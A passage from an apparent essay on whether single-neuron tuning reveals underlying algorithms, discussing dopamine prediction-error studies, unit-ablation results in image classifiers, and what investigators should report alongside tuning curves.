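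### Dopamine neurons

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that most midbrain dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted, at their usual rate when it matches the prediction, and less when it is worse. Whittington and Dorrell say these responses showed that the brain uses temporal-difference learning.

A pooled recording would have been enough to see the basic pattern. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* used an optical fibre to measure the combined activity of many dopamine neurons in rats, and found a clear prediction-error signal. Pooling works because these neurons respond alike and a genetic marker separates them from their neighbours. The signal would have been much harder to find if the recording had also included every other cell nearby.

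Single neurons matter more for *distributional* reinforcement learning, a refinement in which different neurons learn optimistic or pessimistic predictions and together represent the whole range of possible rewards. Suppose one neuron's change in firing is $r-2$ for a reward of size $r$, and another's is $r-6$. Their sum, $2r-8$, is the same as for two identical neurons that each respond with $r-4$, so a pooled recording can't distinguish the two pairs. Rotating the first pair's responses by 45 degrees also hides the difference between its neurons, because one rotated unit then switches from negative to positive at $r=4$ and the other doesn't depend on the reward.

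According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, real dopamine neurons switch at different reward sizes, and each neuron's switching point correlates with how strongly it weights good surprises relative to bad ones. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. Of the cases here, this one best supports recording individual cells.

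It is less clear that dopamine responses identify temporal-difference learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone predicts sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this, and their dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36. With ten minutes between trials, they needed 8.8 on average, and the dopamine response appeared after 3.6. Total training time was about the same in both groups, so fitting ten times as many trials into that time did not speed up learning.

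Standard temporal-difference models treat the amount learned per trial as an adjustable number and don't predict this rule. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which each reward prompts the animal to learn which cues came before it. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) proposes another algorithm that produces responses like prediction errors.

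It is also unclear what dopamine neurons predict. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo et al., 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues unrelated to reward. Researchers learned a great deal from the tuning of single dopamine neurons, which narrowed the candidates to algorithms that learn from prediction errors, but several such algorithms remain.

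### Selective units that hardly matter

A unit can have a clear tuning curve and still contribute little to the output. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured the selectivity of each unit in several image classifiers. They took the difference between a unit's average response to the class it responded to most and its average response to all the others, then divided by the sum of the two averages. They then silenced the units one at a time. In a digit classifier, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the resulting damage to performance. In a classifier of small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

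Later studies complicated this result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that silencing one unit often harms a few particular classes, and that this harm is more class-specific for units than for randomly rotated directions. For overall accuracy, the advantage of real units over random directions was small. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that gains on some classes can hide losses on others, and that the class harmed is not always the unit's preferred class.

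Silencing a unit also can't show whether the network needed selective units at all. To test this, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that networks didn't need selectivity, and that in some cases it made them perform worse.

These findings count against the assumption that a selective unit must be important, but an unimportant unit can still be informative about an algorithm. If a 128-unit network devotes 32 equally strong units to each point of the twisted XOR task, silencing one unit weakens the output for its point by about 3% and causes no mistakes, but that unit's tuning still reveals the algorithm. Class selectivity can't distinguish the two solutions' algorithms, because every unit in both solutions responds to only one class and so has the maximum score of 1.

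The penalty experiments are a more serious problem for the thesis. They show that ReLU networks can be accurate with very different degrees of selectivity, so any claim that tuning is fixed must depend on further constraints.

### Unknown costs and imperfect optima

Nobody knows exactly what those constraints are in the brain. Whittington and Dorrell think the brain's energy budget probably depends on firing rates and the strength of connections, but they don't know the formula. *Convex Efficient Coding* uses squared penalties "for mathematical convenience". *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) adds that much of the brain's energy goes into maintaining working synapses, which suggests that the number of connections could matter as well as their strength.

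The choice of weight penalty can change which solution is predicted. In the twisted XOR task, if the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, the two-unit solution has a penalty of $4/\sqrt\Delta$. The four-unit solution, which has one unit per point, can reduce its penalty to 8 for any Δ by ignoring the third input. The two solutions then tie at Δ = 0.25 instead of 0.82. At Δ = 0.5, switching from the squared to the absolute penalty changes the favoured solution from four units to two, with absolute penalties of 8 and 5.66 respectively.

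A theorist can reply that many predictions don't depend on the exact formula. The result on range independence, for example, holds for a family of activity penalties. But the theorist has to check this for each prediction.

The argument also depends on learning or evolution getting close to the optimum. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer to the network in the context task, training went differently in each of 100 runs and did not always find the best features. Brains may not reach the optimum either, since a more efficient rotation of the mouse V1 code exists. Whittington and Dorrell reply that trained networks often resemble the brain anyway, probably because training has a poorly understood bias towards simple solutions. If so, tuning may still be a guide to the algorithm, but the theory of optimal codes would not fully explain why.

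The thesis is difficult to test directly in a brain, because one would already have to know the algorithm from evidence other than tuning. Whittington and Dorrell therefore regard the thesis as far from substantiated. They also defend the weaker claim that single neurons are one useful source of evidence among several and that there is no reason to ignore them. The grid-cell and dopamine work supports this weaker claim well.

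### What to report beside a tuning curve

A tuning curve is easier to interpret if the investigator lists the constraints behind the interpretation, such as nonnegative activity or a particular penalty on energy use, and checks whether a different plausible penalty would lead to different tuning. Listing the rival algorithms and the tuning each would produce also helps, because a recording can't be used to distinguish algorithms that would all produce the same curve.

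The report should list every variable the experimenter measured and which combinations of their values occurred. A unit can look mixed because of a variable that nobody recorded, or appear to mix two variables because some combinations of their values never occurred.

A rotation control shows whether the result depends on the recorded axes. When the similarity matrix distinguishes the competing algorithms, as in the twisted XOR task, the investigator can rely less on individual units.

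Finally, the report needs a causal test, described in enough detail to judge it. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activity did more damage than setting it to zero, so the replacement value matters. Silencing groups of similar units together guards against duplicates, and separate results for each class or behaviour can reveal harm that doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

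The test should also be one for which the rival algorithms predict different results. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, mice will press a lever to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, but many learning algorithms would predict that. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes a more informative experiment, in which rats had their dopamine neurons stimulated while they learned which events follow which. If dopamine only added value to whatever came before it, as the simplest temporal-difference account holds, the earlier cues should have become valuable in themselves. Instead, the rats learned to associate those cues with the events that followed.
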